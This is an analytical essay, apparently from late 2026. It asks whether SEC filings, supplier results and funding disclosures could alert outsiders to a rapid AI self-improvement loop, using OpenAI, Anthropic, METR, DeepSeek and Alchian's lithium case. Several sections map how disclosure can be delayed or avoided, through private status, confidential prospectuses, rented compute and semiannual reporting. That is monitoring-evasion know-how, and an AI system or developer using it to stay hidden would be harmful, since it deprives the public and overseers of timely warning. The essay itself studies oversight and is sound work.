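Form D is the only one of these filings that an ordinary private developer is likely to have to file. According to the SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024), it is due within 15 days after the first investor can no longer back out, so it may follow months of negotiation. The notice goes straight onto EDGAR, the SEC's public database. But only sales under certain legal exemptions require it.

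The 8-K has the shortest deadline, but many compute contracts may not require one. *How to Read an 8-K*, a bulletin from the SEC's investor education office, explains that companies must report material agreements outside the ordinary course of business. In its example, a retailer with a chain of stores generally would not have to report leasing one more. An AI developer with a dozen cloud contracts could make the same argument about the next one.

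Disclosure might depend on the legal form of the deal, though. The bulletin describes a separate duty to report material financial obligations, including leases. A developer that leases a dedicated data centre may have to disclose the deal within days, while one that buys the same capacity as a cloud service may not.

Quarterly and annual reports are harder to avoid. Large established companies have 40 days to file a quarterly report. A newly listed company has 45 because, according to *3.7 Periodic Reporting Requirements*, the shorter deadlines apply only after it has reported for 12 months and filed one annual report. Anthropic's amended prospectus already covered the third quarter of 2026, so the next accounts it must publish are those in its annual report, due by March 31, 2027. A deal signed on October 1, 2026 could in principle stay out of its accounts for six months, though large companies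 usually announce results before the deadline.

A company that lists partway through a year can get extra time to file its first quarterly report. Under federal regulations (eCFR), the report is due on the normal date or 45 days after the company's registration takes effect, whichever is later. If a developer's registration took effect on August 10, 2027 and included accounts to March 31, its second-quarter report would be due on September 24 instead of in mid-August.

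Most of these rules don't bind a private developer such as OpenAI. Under the SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* (2024), a company must start reporting if it lists shares on a US exchange. It must also report if it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 registered shareholders or 500 who are not accredited investors (broadly, people with enough wealth or income to buy private shares). Staff who received shares under a pay plan don't count, so a developer can employ thousands of shareholders and remain private. It then has no general duty to publish its accounts, purchase commitments or a new compute contract.

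### Anthropic's prospectus: 147 days in private

Companies can also keep a prospectus private while SEC staff review it. The SEC's *Draft Registration Statement Processing Procedures Expanded* requires a company to publish the prospectus and its earlier drafts at least 15 days before the road show, the series of meetings in which it presents the offer to investors. The rule sets no deadline for the road show, and a company that abandons its plans before publishing the drafts can keep them private.

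Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus. The company said only that it might sell shares after the review, and gave no price, number of shares or financial accounts. The prospectus became public 147 days later, on October 26. OpenAI submitted its draft on June 8, and its prospectus was still not public 180 days later, on December 5.

The newest accounts in Anthropic's October prospectus ended on June 30, 118 days before publication. A cost recorded on April 1 would have been 208 days old by then. The contract descriptions were much more recent and included SpaceX agreements from as late as October, so the main delay was in learning how much compute the company had already used.

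Another rule soon forced Anthropic to update the accounts. A newly registering company can't complete its offering with accounts that are 135 or more days old. FutureSearch's *On what date will Anthropic price its initial public offering (IPO)?* calculated that the June figures would expire on November 12, only two days after the earliest permitted start of the road show. On November 2 Anthropic published an amendment with figures for the quarter to September 30, which were 33 days old. Outsiders learned from this amendment of the $5.0 billion spent on short-term compute.

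Anyone reading the press could have avoided some of the delay, because Reuters saw a draft in September. The SEC's questions to Anthropic and the company's answers will take longer to appear. Linklaters' *SEC expands confidential submission options for registration statements* says that SEC staff release this correspondence at least 20 business days after a registration takes effect, so Anthropic's will appear in December 2026 at the earliest. Such letters can contain useful details, as SpaceX's did.

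### The proposal for half-yearly reports

Outsiders may soon have to wait longer, because in May 2026 the SEC proposed letting companies file one interim report a year instead of three. The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026) argues that this would save companies time and money, and notes that the European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan already require only half-yearly reports. Companies could choose each year whether to switch, and could still publish quarterly results.

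The SEC had not adopted the proposal by early December 2026. Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) reports more than 200,000 public comments, 99% of them opposed, and says the SEC intends to go ahead anyway.

If the proposal took effect in 2027 and Anthropic switched, a contract it signed on January 1 might first appear in a required interim report in mid-August instead of mid-May. The change would also let a company preparing its first share sale file a prospectus as late as August 13 with accounts that ended on December 31. Those accounts would be 225 days old, almost twice as old as Anthropic's.

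### The suppliers' calendar

Suppliers often publish results well before their legal deadlines. SpaceX's report for the third quarter of 2026 was available 22 days after the quarter ended, on October 22. Nvidia took about three weeks to announce its results for the quarter to October 25. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet usually report in late January, April, July and October, while Oracle and Broadcom have quarters that end in different months. An outsider who follows all of them therefore gets new information in most months.

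TSMC's monthly sales come out even sooner, by about the 10th of the next month under Taiwanese rules. But these figures cover chips that TSMC has already sold, and an advanced chip takes several months to make. A cloud company's results could therefore reveal a developer's new order before TSMC had earned anything from it. If the developer rented chips that were already running, TSMC's sales wouldn't change.

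Foreign suppliers can also take longer to disclose contracts. The SEC exempts many foreign companies from quarterly reports, and they may have up to six months after the first half of their financial year ends to file accounts for that half. Nscale might qualify for this exemption, so outsiders could learn about a developer's contract with Nscale later than they would learn about one with Amazon.

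### A feedback loop that starts on March 1, 2027

Suppose that on March 1, 2027 a developer starts using AI that can do all of its research, and a software feedback loop begins. The developer notices the acceleration by mid-April and starts looking for more compute on May 1.

If the developer moves fast, it signs a deal on May 17 to rent chips that are already running, and its first new investor commits on June 1. More likely, it signs a long-term contract on August 2 and the first investor commits on September 1. These signing dates are guesses, but most of the disclosure dates below follow from legal deadlines and the suppliers' usual calendar.

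| Source | Earliest trace | Likely trace | What it would show | How easily it could pass for ordinary growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding round, if the developer is private | June 16 (Form D) | September 16 (Form D) | The developer is raising money | Very easily |
| Messages to investors | May (leak) | August (leak during a funding round) | Higher forecasts for compute spending | Easily, unless research takes a much larger share |
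| Supply contract | May 17 (announcement) | August (announcement or leak) | Amount, length and start date | Easily, though urgent buying at a high price would be unusual |
| Suppliers' results | July 22 (rental revenue) | Late October (contracted revenue) | Higher totals, perhaps from one unnamed customer | Very easily |
| Developer's own filings, if it is listed | May 17 (risk factors) | November 15 (purchase commitments) | A warning about faster research, then larger commitments | The commitments easily, the warning hardly at all |

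The first sign of a change in a listed developer's filings might appear in its risk factors rather than in its spending figures. Its report for the first quarter would be due on May 17 and would have to include any material changes in those risk factors. If faster research counted as one, the developer would have to mention it even if it hadn't ordered any chips. However, a developer that had already disclosed faster research, as Anthropic has, could repeat the same passage, and outsiders would need new wording or a new measurement to learn that the pace had increased again.

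Outsiders can't count on an announcement of the August supply contract, since Anthropic's own announcements left out nearly two thirds of its planned spending. If there isn't one, they would probably have to look for the contract in the supplier's total at the end of October.

A private developer has no required filing in the last row until it prepares to go public. If it submitted a draft prospectus on May 1 and took as long as Anthropic to make it public, the document would appear on September 25. Half-yearly reporting could also delay the listed developer's disclosure. The August contract would come too late for the interim report on the first half of the year, and a company in Anthropic's position could wait to disclose it until the annual report, due on February 29, 2028, almost exactly a year after the loop began.

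Evidence of a change could also appear before the change itself. A developer that expected its AI to take over research in March might have signed for more compute the previous autumn. Outsiders would then have had the evidence early without knowing what it meant.

### When the hardware arrives

The compute would usually arrive well after the deal is disclosed. At Anthropic's usual lead time of 12 to 18 months, the compute in the August 2 contract would arrive between August 2028 and February 2029. New chips alone can be running sooner if the buyer has a finished building with enough electricity. Epoch AI assumes that chips take one or two quarters to install after the sale.

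The largest sites, such as those planned for OpenAI in Ohio, take longest to build. An outsider who waited for one to open would learn of the developer's plans years after it made them.

Renting chips that are already running, as Anthropic did from SpaceX, avoids most of this wait. In the example, the developer could have extra compute by June 2027, but only if another company had enough to spare. SpaceX's first results to include the rent would come in late July, so the developer could be using the chips before outsiders saw any revenue from them.

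### How far the loop could get before anyone saw it

Forethought has estimated how fast such a loop could run. Its model starts when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, so research labour grows 900-fold. It assumes that compute stays fixed and that nobody pauses the work for safety checks.

Forethought expects software progress to become 2 to 32 times as fast at first, with a median of 8. Surveys of AI researchers had pointed to 10 to 28 times, and a simple economic model to 15. It chose a lower median partly because earlier AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

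After that first jump, progress could speed up or slow down. Forethought thinks there is about a 60% chance that it would keep accelerating, at least initially. Over the whole range of assumptions, it gives these probabilities:

| AI progress at the recent pace | Chance that it takes a year or less | Chance that it takes four months or less |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
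| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

The researchers write that "we don't put much faith in the specific numbers". The greatest uncertainty may be how far software can improve before it reaches a fundamental limit. They estimate, partly by guesswork, that efficiency could still rise by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion. Other forecasts differ even more. Forethought cites Nick Bostrom's 2014 view that AI could plausibly go from human level to superintelligence in days or weeks. It also cites a 2025 argument by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett that a software loop would probably end before algorithms became more than ten times as efficient.

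How useful the financial traces would be depends heavily on the initial speed-up. Forethought assumes that half of recent AI progress came from software and half from compute, so with compute fixed, three years of AI progress would require six years' worth of software progress. The next table shows how long that software progress would take if the initial speed never changed.

| Software progress | Time for three years of AI progress | Date reached in the example | What could be public by then |
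|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times as fast | About 2¼ months | May 8, 2027 | At most a leak |
| 8 times as fast | 9 months | December 1, 2027 | Traces from all five sources |
| Twice as fast | 3 years | March 1, 2030 | Several years of reports |

In the fastest case, the developer would have made three years' worth of progress about a week after it started looking for compute. It wouldn't have signed anything by then, so outsiders could not learn of the change from funding rounds, contracts, suppliers' results or the developer's own accounts. They might learn of it from a leaked forecast if the developer had already told investors what was happening. Otherwise they would have to rely on something unrelated to purchases, such as an employee speaking out.

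At 8 times the usual speed, outsiders could find out while the loop was still running, but much of the progress would already have happened. The developer would be making four years of AI progress every year. It would have made about ten months of progress by May 17, when it could first announce a contract, and 20 months by August 2, when it would more likely sign one. By November 15, when a listed developer's larger commitments would probably appear in its filings, it would have made 34 months of progress.

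Only supply contracts and the risk factors have a reasonable chance of giving useful notice at this speed. A Form D could appear in June, but a private developer that raises money every year would file one anyway. Suppliers' results would mostly help confirm a suspicion outsiders already had.

### A slower loop that runs short of compute

Doubling the speed of software progress would produce three years of AI progress in three years, which is no faster than AI was already improving with growing supplies of compute. A loop this weak could also fade. In Forethought's model, each doubling of software takes longer or shorter than the one before, according to

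next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)).

Here *r* is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles, and *p* measures how much researchers gain from working in parallel. Progress slows if *r* is below 1. Forethought's median for *r* is 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

A shortage of compute is one reason *r* might be low. Forethought first estimated *r* at about 4, then cut it to 3 because the developer couldn't run a growing number of experiments, and to 1.7 because the developer couldn't test new algorithms on ever larger machines. Forethought finally cut it to 1.2 to allow for software improvements becoming harder to find. Stronger compute limits could easily have taken the estimate below 1.

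With *r* at 0.4 and *p* at its median of 0.3, each doubling would take about 37% longer than the last. Software had recently been doubling every three months. At twice that speed, the first doubling would take 1.5 months, and the next three would take about 2.0, 2.8 and 3.8 months. By the fourth, progress would be slower than before the loop began. The developer would complete about 4.4 doublings in the first year, compared with four at the old pace.

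This may even be too optimistic about a compute shortage. In Forethought's model, extra research labour can replace missing compute without limit, so a developer that could not proceed without more experiments would slow down sooner than the model implies.

All five sources could reveal this slower loop, because the developer would soon want more compute for experiments. By November 15, when the last of the likely traces appeared, the developer's software would be only about two months ahead of the old trend. Suppliers' results and the developer's filings would be most useful, since outsiders could compare several quarters and look for a lasting change in growth. But the loop would have barely changed the developer's progress, and outsiders would have to detect its effects in orders that were already growing several-fold a year.

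The change may also have no clear starting date. In another version of its model, Forethought lets AI's contribution to research build up over five years instead of arriving on one day. The chance of at least ten years of progress in one year then rises from 18% to 32%, partly because the researchers also assume better returns and more room for improvement. Outsiders would have many more reports to study before the fastest period began, but they would see no sudden jump if a developer's orders rose a little more each quarter.

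## Have these signals ever given away hidden progress?

In November 2026 outsiders had two rare chances to compare a developer's finances with its internal progress. METR reported on its 11-week study of Anthropic, and OpenAI published a record of how well its models predict text. Both showed that progress had sped up months earlier. Two older cases, from 2025 and 1954, help explain why the financial signals revealed so little.

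### OpenAI's models began to improve faster in February 2026

OpenAI had kept secret its results from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, the company's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that publishing them had taken some thought because they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand".

The measure is called log-perplexity, or pretraining loss, and a lower score is better. As Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains, a tester shows the model some text and records the probability it gave to each token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next. With *p*₁ to *p*ₙ as those probabilities,

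log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*.

OpenAI tested its models on code from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. A perfect model would score 0, and one that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would score 0.69. The first three scores below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the last from 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026).

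| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing mathematical breakthroughs | 0.76 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's scores for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. A fall as large as the one from GPT-4 to the mathematics model would take almost seven years at the old rate and less than one year at the new rate.

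OpenAI's overall progress did not become seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Between 2023 and 2025, this later training greatly improved OpenAI's products while loss hardly changed. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart, according to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, already scored about as well as GPT-5.5 did in 2026, so the break would look less sudden if measured from GPT-4.5.

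The measurements also have problems. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which alone can change the score, and it had only a small amount of text to test on. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, though the blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this.

### What OpenAI's finances showed at the time

OpenAI's spending did not signal the change. Its data centre capacity tripled in 2024 and slightly more than tripled in 2025, and it planned to triple its compute spending again in 2026. The $122 billion funding round that closed in March was about three times the $40 billion round of a year before. If each tripling of compute brought the same improvement, an observer who relied on spending would have predicted a steady fall in loss, rather than the near standstill before 2026 and the steep fall that followed.

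OpenAI's orders departed from their trend between September and November 2025, when the company announced chip partnerships with Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom for at least 26 gigawatts and new cloud contracts worth nearly $600 billion. Most of that capacity was due in late 2026 or later, too late to train the models that brought the loss down. An observer might reasonably have guessed from the orders that OpenAI had seen promising research results, but Altman was describing the plans as a bet on revenue growth as well as on automated science.

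In February 2026, the month of the break in METR's chart, OpenAI told investors to expect less than half the compute spending it had previously discussed. Anyone judging its research by its spending plans would have become less optimistic just as the research sped up.

Research automation may not explain the break. In *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of ordinary human research at once. Brockman had described Spud, a model from around March 2026, in much the same way. OpenAI would also have had plenty of room to scale up, because it had kept adding compute while its pretraining was stuck. gw thinks this should be the default explanation. This explanation fits the public facts well, though it doesn't rule out some help from AI.

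If gw is right, outsiders could have foreseen part of what happened. OpenAI's capacity had grown more than ninefold in two years, and people who followed the industry knew that its larger pretraining runs had disappointed. They could have inferred that OpenAI would be able to make a big jump once it solved its technical problems, but not when that would happen.

OpenAI's reported decision to halt its video generator, Sora, may have been a better clue. gentic.news, an AI news aggregator, reports that the company did this to free compute for Spud, and gave up a $1 billion investment from Disney as a result. If this is accurate, OpenAI was willing to lose a product and a large investment for one model. No supplier's accounts would have shown the change, because OpenAI was moving compute it already had.

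Better training data can also reduce loss without any new chips. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data improved results as much as using up to 12 times as much compute, and better model design as much as using 3.7 times as much. If the two gains multiply, the same chips could do the work of up to about 44 times as many. The models were tiny by OpenAI's standards, and the study measured benchmark scores rather than loss, so the figures may be quite different for a leading developer.

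### Anthropic's orders mostly followed its sales

There is better evidence that AI sped up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data that outsiders can't normally see, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's main public measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

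*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credited AI with about 80% of the acceleration under way in October 2026, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other developers' models, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

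The next table sets Anthropic's orders and sales beside what it was disclosing about its research.

| When | Orders and sales | Research |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Announces data centre expansion, with annualized revenue below $9 billion | Faster progress has begun, according to METR's later estimate |
| January to March 2026 | Revenue and usage roughly triple | In a March poll, the median researcher estimates producing four times as much with AI |
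| March to May 2026 | Signs its largest deals with Google, Amazon and SpaceX | Reports "early signs" of AI speeding up AI research |
| June 2026 | Files confidentially to sell shares | Publishes figures on how much of its code AI writes |
| August 2026 | Agrees to rent capacity from Nscale | States that AI has not yet doubled its pace of progress |
| October 2026 | Publishes its prospectus on October 26 | METR ends its 11 weeks at the company on October 29 |
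| November 2026 | Adds its total commitments to an amended prospectus | Warns that it may soon meet its threshold for faster research, then states that it has; METR publishes its findings on November 5 |

The first order came before the surge in sales. The November expansion was probably not a response to the faster progress that began in October, because Anthropic could hardly have planned data centres on that scale within a month. It had also begun buying chips before then, as Broadcom had disclosed the $10 billion order in September. Anthropic's revenue was already growing tenfold a year, which was reason enough to expand.

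After that, orders closely tracked revenue. The table below compares Anthropic's total purchase and lease commitments with its run-rate revenue. The first two totals are upper limits because some commitments overlap, and the June row uses the run-rate from late May.

| Date | Run-rate revenue | Commitments | Commitments per $1 of run-rate revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $10 billion | Up to $105 billion | Up to $10.50 |
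| June 2026 | About $47 billion | Up to $587 billion | Up to $12.50 |
| Early November 2026 | $81 billion | $901 billion | $11.10 |

Commitments and revenue both grew more than eightfold in ten months. An outsider who knew only that Anthropic had promised about $10 for each dollar of revenue at the end of 2025 could have predicted the November total to within about 10%. The orders contained almost nothing that sales could not explain, even though this was a period in which METR thinks AI was making research much faster. (Some of those sales may, of course, have come from the faster research.)

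METR's finding also fits the earlier theory about the value of compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must help researchers for overall progress to become twice as fast. Overall progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute, so if compute keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve about two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, labour must grow by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find.

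In the worked example of a software feedback loop, increasing labour tenfold made extra compute 3.4 times as valuable. Anthropic may therefore have wanted more compute for research by the autumn, but its customers were also short of capacity.

### What Anthropic disclosed in May and June

Outsiders learned about the faster research from Anthropic's own statements well before they saw its full commitments. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described a research agenda in which Anthropic reported that AI was contributing to AI research and promised to publish more. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gave figures for AI-written code and the results of several experiments.

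In one test, Anthropic asks each new model to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the starting code leaves a lot of room for improvement, so real training runs would speed up far less.

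In another experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had worked for about a week and closed 23% of the gap between poor supervision and ideal training. The agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of compute. People still chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Anthropic spent an average of $18,000 on compute about every 25 seconds that quarter, so no set of accounts could have revealed the experiment.

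In the June report, Anthropic also says it thinks its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, and that the true benefit in March was somewhat below the fourfold estimate in its staff poll. An outsider could conclude from the report that AI was helping a lot, but not that overall progress had doubled.

Even well-informed outsiders did not expect this acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial one, although both could read the public deal announcements. Mowshowitz adds that people who looked only at released models could still argue that the pace had barely changed, apart from a single jump. Internal models made the acceleration much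 harder to dismiss.

Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration below a factor of 2 but hid some of the company's uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below 2 and added that a higher figure was plausible. A reader of the public version could easily have pictured a much smaller effect.

The cause is still disputed. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argues that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic may simply have made the same change a year later. The break in late 2025 is also visible in public test scores. METR's view that non-AI factors contributed at that stage is compatible with this explanation, but METR also saw redacted evidence that AI was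 sustaining the faster pace. Outsiders can't determine the cause from the public data, and Anthropic's orders don't help, since it would have needed more compute for its growing sales in either case.

### Investors misread DeepSeek

On January 27, 2025, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, erasing almost $600 billion of its market value. Investors were reacting to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose models came close to the best American ones with much less compute. DeepSeek had reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour. The dollar figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the cost of buying the chips.

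Before the end of 2024, DeepSeek's progress left almost no trace in funding rounds, contracts or filings. The hedge fund High-Flyer financed the company, so DeepSeek did not need to raise money from outside investors, and it published no accounts. It trained V3 on only about 2,000 chips, too few to stand out in Nvidia's sales.

DeepSeek revealed its methods itself in the V3 technical report, which included the cost figure. It published the report in late December, so anyone could read it a month before Nvidia's shares fell. Investors reacted only after DeepSeek had released its reasoning model R1 on January 20 and its app had reached the top of the American download charts.

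Investors were wrong if they thought that cheaper training would reduce chip sales. Nvidia's revenue was $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended that January, $68.1 billion a year later and $115.8 billion by October 2026. Barnett's argument about better algorithms would predict this growth, though sales might have grown just as fast without DeepSeek. The 17% fall in the share price may still have been rational. We would expect a drop of that size if investors saw a one-in-three chance that Nvidia would turn out to be worth half as much.

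The episode suggests that a secret software breakthrough would be hard to detect from share prices. Some traders who learned of one would sell Nvidia's shares because developers might need fewer chips, while others would buy because each chip had become more useful. An outsider would have to guess which group was larger to know whether a rise or a fall in the price signalled a breakthrough.

### How an economist found the hydrogen bomb's fuel

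In 1954 Armen Alchian, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that worked for the US Air Force, used share prices to identify the secret fuel in the new US hydrogen bomb. Colleagues who knew what it was would not tell him, so he looked up which companies produced the likely materials and compared their share prices. The shares of one small producer, Lithium Corporation of America, had soared, and he correctly concluded that the fuel was lithium. RAND made him withdraw his paper on the subject.

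Joseph Newhard repeated the analysis in *The Stock Market Speaks* (2014), using prices from around the Castle Bravo test of March 1, 1954. Lithium Corporation's shares rose 48% within three weeks of the test and ended the month up 28%. They gained 461% over the year, while the Dow Jones index of large American companies rose about 44%. Alchian later remembered seeing the rise before the bomb was tested, but the clearest movement in March came after the explosion, which was public knowledge.

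Alchian had an easier question than someone watching an AI developer, because he already knew that the bomb existed and had to choose among a few materials. Lithium's other uses, such as in greases, glass and ceramics, made up a small market, so a weapons programme could transform the sales of a company that produced little else. Demand from those other uses was also unlikely to make the company's shares soar at that time.

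Suppose Alchian had started with four equally likely materials, and that lithium shares had a 60% chance of soaring if lithium was the fuel and a 5% chance if it was not. The rise would then have been 12 times as likely if lithium was the fuel, and seeing it would have raised the probability of lithium from 25% to 80%. With the likelihood ratio of 1.5 used earlier, a doubling of a developer's compute orders would raise a probability of 25% to only 33%.

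These numbers are invented, and the story may make the method look more reliable than it is. People remember Alchian because he was right. An analyst who follows several small companies will occasionally see a share price soar for no good reason.

AI chips lack the properties that made lithium informative. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic calls training runs "far easier to conceal than missile silos" and notes that their inputs are general-purpose. The same chips can run automated researchers or serve customers, and thousands of other companies buy them. An order for a chip made for one developer, like the one OpenAI is designing with Broadcom, would reveal the buyer, but not whether the chips were for research or for ChatGPT.
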